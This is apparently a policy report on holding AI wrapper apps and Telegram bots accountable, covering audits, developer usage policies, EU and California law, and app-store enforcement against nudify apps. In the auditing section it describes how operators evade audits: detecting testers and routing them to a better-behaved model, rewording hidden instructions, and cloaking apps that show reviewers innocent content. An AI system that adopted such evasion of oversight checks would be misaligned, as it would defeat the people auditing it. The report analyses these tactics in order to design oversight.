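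- Among people who used mobile loans, 35% regretted taking on debt and 48% had cut spending on food to repay it.
- Only 43% of people who had lost money to fraud, met unclear fees or had poor service in the past year tried to get the problem fixed.
- Of those who tried and had lost money, 41% recovered some or all of it.
- 36% of those who sought help spent money doing so, about $3 on average, on things like phone credit and travel. The median loss to fraud was $19.

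Giving up on recovering a small loss can be sensible. An earlier IPA summary, *Understanding Consumer Protection Risks Faced by Kenyan Digital Finance Users*, also found that people who lost money often avoided formal complaint channels and rarely got a prompt solution when they used them.

No survey seems to have asked borrowers whether they looked up a lender in an official register before borrowing. Probably few do. Only 37% of people in the 2025 survey compared prices before choosing a provider, and checking a register takes more effort and offers a less obvious reward. Borrowers may also not know where to complain. One Kenyan whom Munyendo and colleagues interviewed wanted European-style privacy rules and didn't know who handled privacy in Kenya, although the country had passed a data protection law in 2019. Other borrowers did complain to the data protection regulator, whose slow response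 Global Voices blames partly on legal loopholes.

For these reasons, public registers probably do more good when gatekeepers check them than when borrowers do. A parent who messages Dr Amina at night about a sick child is in much the same position as a borrower who needs cash by morning, but has no register to check.

### What an audit of wrappers would have to inspect

LoanWatch started from official registers and left out unlicensed lenders and those without an app. A similar audit of AI wrappers would miss most informal operators and every Telegram bot. Auditors would have to search app stores and messaging platforms instead of starting from a list.

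The larger difficulty is that no file on the phone shows the instructions a wrapper gives its model. A loan app must declare that it requests access to the borrower's contacts, but the instruction to answer as a paediatrician called Dr Amina is on the operator's server, and the operator can rewrite it at any time without submitting a new version to an app store. Auditors could read such instructions by intercepting requests from apps that bypass the operator's server, but most of the apps that Gao and colleagues tested sent requests through that server.

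The remaining sources are the operator and the model developer. An operator could show auditors harmless instructions while running different ones, so the developer's copy is far more reliable. Reading only the instructions would also intrude less on users than reading their conversations, although some operators insert personal details into the instructions.

Auditors would then need a rule as specific as "do not read call logs". A ban on telling a model to claim to be a human doctor would be specific enough, but a general duty to behave responsibly would not. Language models could compare thousands of sets of instructions with the rule, and people could review the ones they flagged. As with permissions, a match would not prove harm, since a bot posing as a paediatrician might be a practice tool for medical students. The check could also miss harmful bots, because one that writes scam messages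 for anyone who asks might have no suspicious instructions.

Auditors would also need to know that the product they examined is the one people use. Akanji and colleagues recommend that registers of loan apps include a hash for each approved version, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. For a wrapper, the register would have to record the model and the fixed part of the hidden instructions as well as the app. The model developer could then report any change. Honest operators often adjust their instructions, so the register would have to accept updates within minutes, and somebody would have to decide which changes need another review.

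Auditors can answer some questions only by using the product, as researchers have done with custom chatbots. They would have to ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary. They would also have to look like ordinary users, since an operator that recognises a tester can send the test to a better-behaved model. Chatting would not show whether the operator keeps or sells what people type. Auditors would need access to the operator's server to learn that, just as they would need access to a lender's server to learn what it does with an address book.

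Resellers make all of this harder because the developer receives many operators' instructions through one account. The developer could still partly separate them, since requests from one bot usually begin with the same hidden text. It could also search other accounts for that text to find a bot that had returned after a ban. The operator could avoid a match by having a model reword the instructions, which would take seconds.

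## Contracts and statutes: who is responsible on paper for an AI app

An auditor can check a wrapper only against written rules. Many of the most specific rules for AI apps are in model developers' contracts with their API customers. Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and California have added statutes. The contracts and the European statutes both put the first duty on the operator, who may be impossible to find, but they differ on who is responsible next.

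### What an operator agrees to

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. Dr Amina, the Telegram bot that answers as a paediatrician, breaks both rules.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about a diagnosis, treatment or dose before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation. General information is exempt, so a bot may explain how fever medicines work but may not tell a parent how much to give a particular child without that review. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

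Anthropic also requires public chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI, at the start of each session or in the app itself. The operator doesn't have to name Anthropic or its model, Claude, so a parent who follows bad advice may never learn which company's model wrote it.

Google spreads its rules over several documents. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit medical advice and any app that under-18s are likely to use. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans uses such as making fake intimate images and helping with self-harm. Google's general terms for all its APIs, last modified in 2021, forbid customers to disguise their own identity or their app's. They also allow Google to check compliance by using the customer's app, as an outside auditor would have to.

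Developers of open-weight models can set rules for using them but have much less to withhold from operators that break those rules. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in 2025, comes with a use policy that bans the unlicensed practice of medicine. An operator that breaks the policy loses the licence and must delete the model, but Meta can't see the operator's server. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that puts no limits on use.

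| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Needs a licensed professional | Needs review by a qualified person | Forbidden | No unlicensed practice | No rule |
| Reselling access | Needs approval | Needs approval | No sublicensing | Allowed under the same licence | Allowed |
| Who is excluded | US-embargoed countries, people under sanctions | Unsupported regions and firms mostly owned from them | Anyone outside the available regions | People and firms based in the EU | Nobody |
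| Who pays if a harmed user sues the developer | Customer | Customer, if it broke the rules | Customer, if it is a business | Customer | No clause |
| Main sanction | Suspension | Suspension or termination | Suspension without notice | Loss of the licence | None |

Anthropic's policy says it also applies to the end users of products built on Claude, but those users may never have seen it. The commercial terms deal with this by making the customer responsible for what those users do. Under the services agreement OpenAI published in May 2025, for example, a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its app.

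### Who pays, and how much

A parent might sue the model developer over Dr Amina's advice. In most of these contracts, the operator has promised to indemnify the developer, which means paying for its legal defence and any damages. OpenAI's clause is the broadest because it covers any claim related to the customer's app, even if the app broke no rule. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover claims about the customer's inputs and about uses that break Anthropic's policies. In return, Anthropic and OpenAI give customers a much narrower indemnity, against claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list six exceptions to this indemnity.

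OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms set no cap on the operator's indemnity, so on paper an operator with $8,000 could owe millions. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. The clause gives the developer almost no protection against an anonymous bot owner, though it does protect against a company like Codeway, which can pay.

Both companies cap most other claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Google's cap is six months' fees. An honest operator that spends $40 a month could therefore recover at most $480 from OpenAI or $240 from Google for most breaches of contract. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of suspending an account. OpenAI lets customers appeal enforcement decisions, and Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify a customer it suspends. These protections are much weaker than those a Kenyan lender has when the central bank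 wants to revoke its licence.

A harmed user can't enforce the usage policy either. Google's general terms expressly deny rights to third parties, so a parent couldn't sue Dr Amina's operator for breaking its promise to Google. Only the developer can act on a breach, and it may prefer to keep the operator as a paying customer.

### Resellers and excluded countries

OpenAI forbids customers from reselling access to their accounts or buying, selling or transferring API keys. Anthropic's usage policy bans unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and forbids opening another account to get around a ban. Its commercial terms require customers to help verify their identity when the company makes a reasonable request, which is weaker than checking every customer at sign-up.

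*Real Money, Fake Models* lists country restrictions among the reasons for using resellers. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that firms from excluded countries were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. It therefore barred any company more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, such as China, wherever the company operates. Anthropic can apply this rule to a company that files accounts. But an operator in an excluded country who pays a shadow API in cryptocurrency has no ownership structure to inspect and is not a party to the contract that should bind them.

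### From reviewing every app to reviewing resellers

In the early years of its API, OpenAI screened apps much as Google now screens Indian lenders. A customer had to submit an app for review and wait for approval before launching it. The rules were quite specific. In February 2021, for instance, OpenAI clarified that it did not allow tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts.

OpenAI's app reviews ended in late 2022, according to the changelog in its usage policies. On 25 October the company stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an app. On 9 November it dropped registration altogether and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. It launched ChatGPT three weeks later. Some accounts date the end of the reviews to 2021, probably because OpenAI dropped the waiting list for API accounts that November.

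OpenAI's decision to stop reviewing apps before launch probably made economic sense. Each review cost money, the number of apps was about to grow enormously, and an approved operator could change its hidden instructions the next day. But the decision also ended registration, which was far cheaper than review and would at least have given OpenAI a list of the apps built on its models, like the register of wrappers that China keeps.

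OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) brings back prior approval for "model-access intermediaries", which it describes as services that let third parties directly access OpenAI's models. An app doesn't need approval merely because it uses a model to power its features. Dr Amina's operator could therefore launch without approval, but the reseller that sold it access would need it. This applies the check where there are fewer firms to inspect, as Percy and d'Avila Garcez recommended for licences.

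The boundary between the two groups is unclear. A Telegram bot called "Free GPT" that forwards each message unchanged gives its users almost direct access, yet its owner could describe it as an app with one feature. The rule also depends on resellers coming forward, and the operator of a shadow API, who already breaks the ban on selling access, seems to have little reason to do so.

### What studies of the policies found

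In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The number and content of the restrictions varied widely between developers, so an operator could look for a model whose developer permits what another forbids. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and argued that strict enforcement can hinder research and other useful work.

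In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) compared the websites, terms and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They also asked older and newer versions of each company's chatbot five questions about user safety and privacy. None of the companies identified on its website which staff, managers or board members were accountable for responsible AI. Aaronson and Moreno argue that users and policymakers will struggle to hold the companies to account without that information.

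The chatbots' answers are weak evidence, as the two researchers acknowledge, because a chatbot has no verified information about its developer's procedures. The study also covered people who use the developers' own chatbots and have accepted their terms, so those users are in a better position than Dr Amina's patients.

To test enforcement, researchers could get a developer's permission to run bots that openly break a rule and measure how long each account stayed active. Developers could also publish how many API customers they have sanctioned under each rule, counting resellers separately.

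### The EU AI Act: the name on the app

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties regardless of who accepted which contract. Under the Act, a company is a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. An operator that builds an app on OpenAI's model and calls it Dr Amina is therefore the provider of Dr Amina. OpenAI remains the provider of the underlying model and has separate duties. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they offer their systems in the EU.

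The Act's definition of supplying a system in the EU requires commercial activity, so an operator might argue that the bot is a hobby. But an activity can be commercial even if users aren't charged, and an operator whose bot recommends a particular brand of syrup would have trouble calling it non-commercial.

Under Article 50, a provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Dr Amina's name and manner would mislead many parents, so its operator must tell them it is an AI no later than when they first use it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

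Article 25, on responsibilities along the value chain, deals with AI systems that change hands or purpose. It concerns "high-risk" systems, which include certain medical devices and tools for screening job applicants. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
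- turns an ordinary AI system to a high-risk purpose.

The original provider then stops being responsible for that system, but it must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. OpenAI's service terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. As well as warning customers, such a term might release a supplier from having to help them comply.

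Companies that supply a general-purpose model must give the firms that build on it documentation of what the model can and can't do, but they don't have to check who those firms are.

Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties. These now start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The amendments kept the chatbot disclosure duty, so an operator that launches a health bot today must tell users that the bot is an AI, but won't have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, testing and human oversight for almost two years. The EU's older medical device rules already cover some of these bots. Under those rules, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device and must meet safety requirements before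 it goes on the market.

The Act's maximum fines are much lower for small operators than the headline figures. Failing to disclose that a chatbot is an AI can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones. An operator with a turnover of €200,000 a year would therefore face at most €6,000, less than two weeks' revenue. Lawmakers meant to protect start-ups, but the rule also makes it cheap for a small, dishonest operator to ignore the duty.

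Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but the Act gives a harmed user no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules, but withdrew it in 2025. A user seeking compensation has to rely on ordinary national law or product liability.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The person has to prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred, and that the defect caused it. The EU's original directive dates from 1985, and lawyers long disputed whether it covered software. A revised directive from 2024 defines software as a product, including software used over the internet. The new directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological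 harm, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A bot already running by then stays under the old rules, at least until its operator changes it substantially.

The revised directive sets out who can be liable, with fallbacks for when the manufacturer is hard to reach:

1. The manufacturer, which includes anyone who presents a product as their own by putting their name on it.
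2. The maker of a defective component that made the whole product defective. Components include digital services that the product needs in order to work.
3. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable.
4. If the injured person can't identify any of these in the EU, a distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
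5. An online marketplace, on the same terms as a distributor, but only if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think it came from the marketplace or a trader under its control.

The fourth rule comes closest to addressing the informal intermediary. A distributor can escape liability by naming its supplier, so it has a strong reason to find out who that supplier is. Naming a supplier is much easier than stopping misconduct, which Kraakman's gatekeepers could be liable for failing to do.

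The directive's fifth rule was designed for goods sold through shops. A Telegram bot involves no shop, and Telegram shows it under the bot's own name, so the rule probably doesn't apply. An app store that displays the developer's name is in a similar position. For products that none of the five rules cover, the directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims but doesn't require them to.

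Two other changes help claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company also can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so the caps and disclaimers in the developers' terms would not stop a parent's claim. Those terms still affect how the developer and operator divide the damages.

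The most serious doubt is whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's health tip and left grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. The revised directive keeps the idea that information as such is not a product, so a model developer could argue that Dr Amina's answer is information too. The better argument seems to be that a health bot, unlike a newspaper that only carries advice, is software whose whole function is to produce it, so a bot that gives a dangerous dose fails at the job it was sold for. Neither side can be sure until the court rules on a case about software.

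The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. An injured person can't sue a company on the basis of the directive alone. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and someone who suffers a loss because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

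### California: no blaming the machine

California has taken a narrower approach, with separate statutes for particular problems. Three took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user over time. The operator must tell users that the bot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. It must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. A person injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The legal fees matter most for small claims, because they give a lawyer a reason to take a case worth $1,000. As with every remedy against an operator, the injured person and their lawyer must first identify someone to sue.

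Under AB 316, a company sued over harm involving an AI system it developed, modified or used can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The law leaves open how to divide blame between operator and developer, but neither can assign a share to the software, which slightly eases the problem of many hands.

AB 489 is the closest fit for Dr Amina. It makes companies that develop or deploy AI systems subject to California's existing bans on falsely implying a medical licence. The state boards that license health professionals enforce it, and they can act before a patient is hurt. The evidence is easy to see because the bot calls itself a doctor.

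### Dr Amina in Spain

Suppose a bot called Dr Amina goes online in January 2027, when the new product liability law is in force in Spain. The bot's anonymous operator uses an American model through a reseller. A mother in Seville asks the bot how much fever medicine to give her son. It tells her to give three times the safe dose, and the boy ends up in hospital.

| Party | Duty on paper | Who could enforce it | Main obstacle |
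|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Disclose that the bot is an AI; meet medical device rules; compensate for a defective product; obey the usage policy | Spanish authorities, the family, the model developer | Nobody knows who or where it is |
| Reseller | Get the developer's approval before reselling; possibly name its supplier as a distributor | The model developer; perhaps the family | The family doesn't know it exists |
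| Model developer | Document the model; compensate if the model was a defective component | EU authorities; the family | The family must identify the model and prove a defect |
| Telegram | Act on illegal content once it knows of it | Spanish or other EU authorities | The bot can return under a new token |

The operator has broken nearly every rule that applies to it. The family's only lead is the phone number Telegram has for whoever set up the bot. A Spanish court could order Telegram to disclose it, but the number may belong to a disposable SIM card or to someone who has since sold the bot's token.

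Spanish authorities can at least take the bot offline. EU market surveillance rules let a national authority order online services to restrict access to a product when it has no other effective way of removing a serious risk. Telegram would probably comply, but the operator could have a new bot running within minutes, so the order would protect only the next few parents and would not help the boy already in hospital.

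The model developer is the defendant most able to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic contract with European customers through Irish companies, although an operator outside Europe would have a contract with the American company. A Spanish court could probably hear the claim because the injury happened in Spain. But the mother has to know which developer to sue. Anthropic's policy lets operators keep the model's name private, and the directive's disclosure rule applies only to a company that is already a defendant. The developer could probably find the conversation by searching its logs for Dr Amina's reply, but the directive doesn't require it to search for someone who hasn't sued it. Requiring operators to display the name of their model, as China does, would solve this problem for honest operators, but Dr Amina's operator would ignore the rule.

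If the family finds the developer, the outcome depends on whether the fault lay in the model or in the operator's instructions. Under the directive, a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The developer would point to the hidden instructions to act as a paediatrician and keep replies short, which could have cut out warnings that the model normally gives. The family would answer that the operator never instructed the model to triple the dose, and that a model able to state the correct dose should do so whatever persona it is given. The logs would help settle this. If the developer had deleted them, or the reseller had altered the request or swapped in a cheaper model, the developer could also argue that its model never wrote the answer.

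The family could instead sue the developer in California, where AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the model acted alone. They would need an American lawyer and would probably have to show negligence or persuade the court to treat the model as a product. The court might also decide that a case about a Spanish child belongs in Spain. SB 243 wouldn't help because it protects only users in California.

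Under its contracts, the developer could close the reseller's account for unapproved resale and, if it could find the reseller, claim its legal costs. If every claim fails, Spain's public health service covers the boy's treatment, and any further compensation depends on whether Spain has set up the optional scheme for victims with nobody to sue.

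## Observation of app stores and messaging platforms: AI apps and bots

Apple and Google set their own rules for AI apps and can enforce them without going to court. Anyone can check how well the rules work by searching a store, then installing and trying the apps that come up. In 2026 campaigners and journalists did this mainly for nudify apps, because a tester can see at once whether an image shows someone undressed. Testing a health bot such as Dr Amina would take a doctor and many more attempts.

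### What the stores ask of AI apps

Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. It also bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank. Apple's guidelines require a developer whose app relies on another company's service to have permission under that service's terms and to show proof if Apple asks. Apple could use this rule to check whether a wrapper has an account with the model developer it names. Since November 2025 Apple has also required apps to get users' consent before sending their personal data to another company's AI.

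Both stores have had trouble with apps that imitate well-known chatbots. In 2023 the security firm Sophos described apps that used ChatGPT's name, gave a few free answers and then charged about $7 a week for something OpenAI offered free. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in 2025, TechCrunch counted more than a dozen apps using the name in Apple's store. Apple then banned the use of another developer's brand in an app's name or icon without approval. This should be one of the easier rules to enforce, because imitators need to display the famous name to attract users, and OpenAI's lawyers can search for it.

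Telegram does not review bots before they launch.

### Three searches for nudify apps

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that campaigns against abuses by large technology companies, searched both stores three times in 2026.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | "Nudify", "undress" and similar terms, plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Seven terms, top 10 results for each | 14 terms, first 15 results for each, from the accounts of invented 13-year-olds |
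| Nudify apps found | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue of those apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals | 27 or 28 by Apple, 31 by Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google | 25 by Apple and 6 by Google while the research was under way |

The investigations all used much the same method. Testers uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional women and asked the app to undress them, or to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body. Tech Transparency Project's January investigation, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, used only free features, so the testers counted some apps based on the sample templates on their home screens. Thirty-eight of the apps were in both stores, so the 102 listings represented 64 different apps.

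The rise from 102 listings to 135 apps does not show that the problem grew, because the October search used more terms and looked further down the results. The April figures are more useful because they include a proportion. About 40% of the apps that came up in either store could undress a woman or put her in very little clothing. Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* also found that the stores helped people search for such apps. When a tester typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw". The top result in three of the Apple searches was an ad for a nudify app, and Apple sells those ads itself.

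The October revenue figure of $3.9 billion is the least reliable. It is 33 times January's, and the 135 apps average about 41 million downloads each, so the list must include some very large general-purpose apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the tally includes apps that could add a bikini or lingerie as well as those that generated nudity. Apple says that some of the apps are mainstream photo and video editors with no nudify function. The $3.9 billion is what the apps took in, although Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) treats it as money that Apple and Google made. At a commission of up to 30%, the stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and much of that probably came from people editing ordinary photos.

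### Which apps changed, and which came back

For the April investigation, the Tech Transparency Project retested some apps from January. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, which had produced nude images, now refused to, although they still put women in bikinis. Collart said it had added OpenAI's moderation tool to check what users typed for harmful content. All three apps were available in Google's store, but the retest doesn't show whether Google had removed and reinstated them or never taken them down.

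Most developers who answered the testers' emails fixed something. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company whose dress-up app had produced a topless image behind an easily dismissed warning, released an update the day it replied. Others never answered, and some emails bounced. Publicity seems to work on firms with a reputation to protect, even without a law or a fine. It does little against a developer whose only contact address no longer works, and the updated apps may have improved only for the prompts that the testers used.

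One app in the April sample, Uncensored AI, was a wrapper in the strict sense. Made by a developer in Tokyo, it showed a notice that xAI, the company behind the Grok model, might process uploaded images. It then undressed the woman in the test photo, although Grok's own app had refused the same kind of request. xAI did not comment, but it had probably put at least some of its safeguards in the Grok app and not in the service it sold to other developers. The developer said he had "no idea" that the model could produce such images. He tightened the settings, renamed the app Chat AI - Simple AI and raised its age rating from 16 to 18, but kept using Grok. xAI could have fixed the fault for every wrapper at once, but the testers could only raise it with each app's developer.

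Removing an app from a store does not remove the copies people have already installed. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) found that removed apps kept working on its test phones. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes a Pennsylvania mother who learned in December 2025 that a student had used an app called Movely to make sexual videos from pictures of her daughter and five other girls. When she later looked for Movely in Apple's store, it was gone, but her own copy still worked and she was still paying for the subscription. Indian borrowers have the same problem with a deleted loan app that already holds their contacts. In Movely's case, the store could do more, since it handles the subscription and could cancel it.

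By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", which had all worked in April. The testers still found apps through terms such as "AI video generator" and "AI kiss". With parental controls on, the Apple account could still download 24 of the apps and the Google account 51, largely because developers set their own apps' age ratings. One face-swapping app, advertised with an image of a sex act, was rated suitable for four-year-olds.

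The three searches exposed the stores well, as they were designed to, but each used a different method. To learn whether removed apps return, a researcher would have to run the same searches every month and compare the code and servers of new apps with those of removed ones.

### Apps that show reviewers something else

A search also misses any app that hides what it does. In November 2026 the magazine WIRED and the nonprofit AI Forensics described a network of more than 400 linked apps and websites that posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors and workout coaches. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes the researcher Paul Bouchaud, who explained that after installation the app sent its server an identifier, the phone's language and a record of where the user had come from. The server used this information to choose between an innocent version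 and an explicit one. Arriving through an ad on Facebook or Instagram appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. Someone who found the same app by searching the store, as the Tech Transparency Project's testers did, would probably have seen the innocent version.

AI Forensics linked 444 apps to the network, but only 27 of them were in Google's store and 21 in Apple's on 11 September, according to a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. The 27 in Google's store had more than 350,000 downloads in total. At its peak, the network registered about 30 new app websites a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), which cites WIRED's investigation. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it the web addresses, and Google had already removed most of the ones in its store. Apple's 19 removals were fewer than the websites the network registered in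 a week at its peak. The operator seems to have kept replacements ready, so a removal did it little harm.

This is better evidence of relaunching than anything in the Indian loan-app record, because the researchers linked the apps through their website settings rather than only counting listings. However, it covers a single network, which was unusually easy to trace because it advertised so heavily. AI Forensics identified over 84,000 matching ads on Meta's platforms from January 2026 onwards.

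WIRED traced the network to Chinese developers and KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong. Registration did not make the company answerable, as it did not reply to WIRED and public traces of its connection to the apps disappeared after the magazine contacted it. Meta had banned KeLing from advertising in 2025, yet the ads continued under payer names that Bouchaud called fake. After WIRED's questions, Meta acted against 11,600 ad accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

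Apple says the apps obeyed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the web content the apps loaded. Apple had already tightened its guidelines on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment on the teen accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, describes a new rule, 2.5.19, against this bait-and-switch tactic and a change to rule 1.2, under which developers who don't fix violations after notice risk removal. In its announcement, Apple acknowledged that the guidelines already prohibited such apps. Tsai, a Mac software developer, took that as proof that new wording was irrelevant, since app review can't catch an app that changes after approval.

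Tsai is right that review before listing cannot catch content that doesn't exist yet, but stores can also check apps afterwards. The researchers found the network by following ads. Apple and Google could do the same by clicking on ads for apps in their stores and installing the apps on ordinary phones that a server wouldn't recognise as theirs. Both companies also have payment records, because users paid through their systems. Holding back a suspect app's payout for 60 days would hurt this kind of operator more than removing the app, though it would also hurt an honest developer suspected by mistake.

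### Bots and websites outside the stores

In 2020 the deepfake-detection firm Sensity reported that users of a Telegram network built around one nudify bot had publicly shared fake nude images of about 105,000 women. In October 2024 WIRED counted at least 50 nudify bots on Telegram. The bots' own pages listed more than 4 million monthly users in total, but that figure counts a person once for each bot they used. After WIRED contacted Telegram, the bots it had found disappeared, and at least one creator promised a replacement.

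That promise was easy to keep, though the creator may lose some users, because they have to find the new bot. Many creators run a separate channel where followers can learn the new address, and Telegram would have to remove that too. Telegram shows how many monthly users each bot has, so a researcher could record the figures for a group of bots and their successors before and after a takedown. That would give the first decent measurement of displacement on a messaging platform.

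Searches also can't find bots whose links circulate only in private groups, and they leave out websites. In 2025 the publication Indicator counted 85 nudify websites with a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. Apple and Google can't remove a website from the internet, but websites rely on infrastructure companies. Bot Mutiny mentions a peer-reviewed study of 88 sites hosting AI-generated intimate images, in which five of these companies, led by Cloudflare, dominated.

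Google plans to verify the developers of all apps on certified Android phones, including apps from outside its store, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expanding to other countries from 2027. Critics objected that this would give Google control over software it doesn't distribute. In response, Google designed a way for users to install unverified apps anyway, with a one-day wait so that a scammer on a call can't rush them through it.

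The plan could make it harder for banned developers to return with new loan apps spread through WhatsApp links, because each would need a new identity. It would do less about nudify apps, because Google already verifies the developers in its own store, and 27 apps from the hidden network were there in September. The plan also doesn't apply to websites, Telegram bots or iPhones. Comparing the number of malicious apps in the first four countries with the number in neighbouring countries would show how much identity checks achieve by themselves.

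### Laws aimed at nudify tools

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law covers publication, so an app that makes the image and leaves the user to share it may fall outside the removal duty. Removal also depends on the victim having seen the image. The October search found plenty of apps five months after the duty began, but this does not show that the law failed, because it was not aimed at the apps themselves.

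Other governments have acted against the tools. Minnesota has banned nudification, and a federal court refused xAI's request to block the ban. Making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one, became a crime in England and Wales in February 2026, and the British government has said it will outlaw supplying the tools as well. The EU amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems that produce such images, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent this use, so it could apply to a general photo editor with weak filters as well as an app sold for undressing people.

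Fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act sets a lower limit for small firms, so an operator with a turnover of €200,000 would face at most €14,000. The ban is more likely to change the behaviour of companies such as DreamFace's developer, and of Apple and Google, which now have a clear legal reason to refuse these apps in Europe. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. American campaigners want to hold the stores directly responsible for the apps. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked state attorneys general to take Apple and Google to court, and in July San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps.

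### WhatsApp shuts out rival assistants

All of these measures depend on gatekeepers refusing more apps. In October 2025 Meta refused a whole category. It changed the terms of the WhatsApp Business API, the interface companies use to message customers, to exclude firms whose main product there was an AI assistant. The rule applied immediately to new API users and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. Customer-support bots could stay, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025).

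Meta said the interface was meant for businesses to serve their customers and was not designed to carry the volume of messages that chatbots sent. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot left the platform, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained.

Competition authorities moved quickly against the terms. Italy's ordered Meta to suspend them in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same in January. The European Commission opened a case in December and gave its preliminary view in February that Meta was probably abusing a dominant position. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, republished the Commission's statement. On 4 March Meta lifted the ban in Europe but began charging rival assistants a fee, which press reports put at roughly 5 to 13 euro cents a message. At that price, a user who got ten replies a day would cost the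 operator between €15 and €39 a month.

The European Commission (2026) concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore access on the old terms. Stan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*, reports that Meta planned to appeal and could face fines of up to 10% of its global revenue. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected the argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order applies only in Europe and can last up to three years while the investigation continues, during which service messages must be free.

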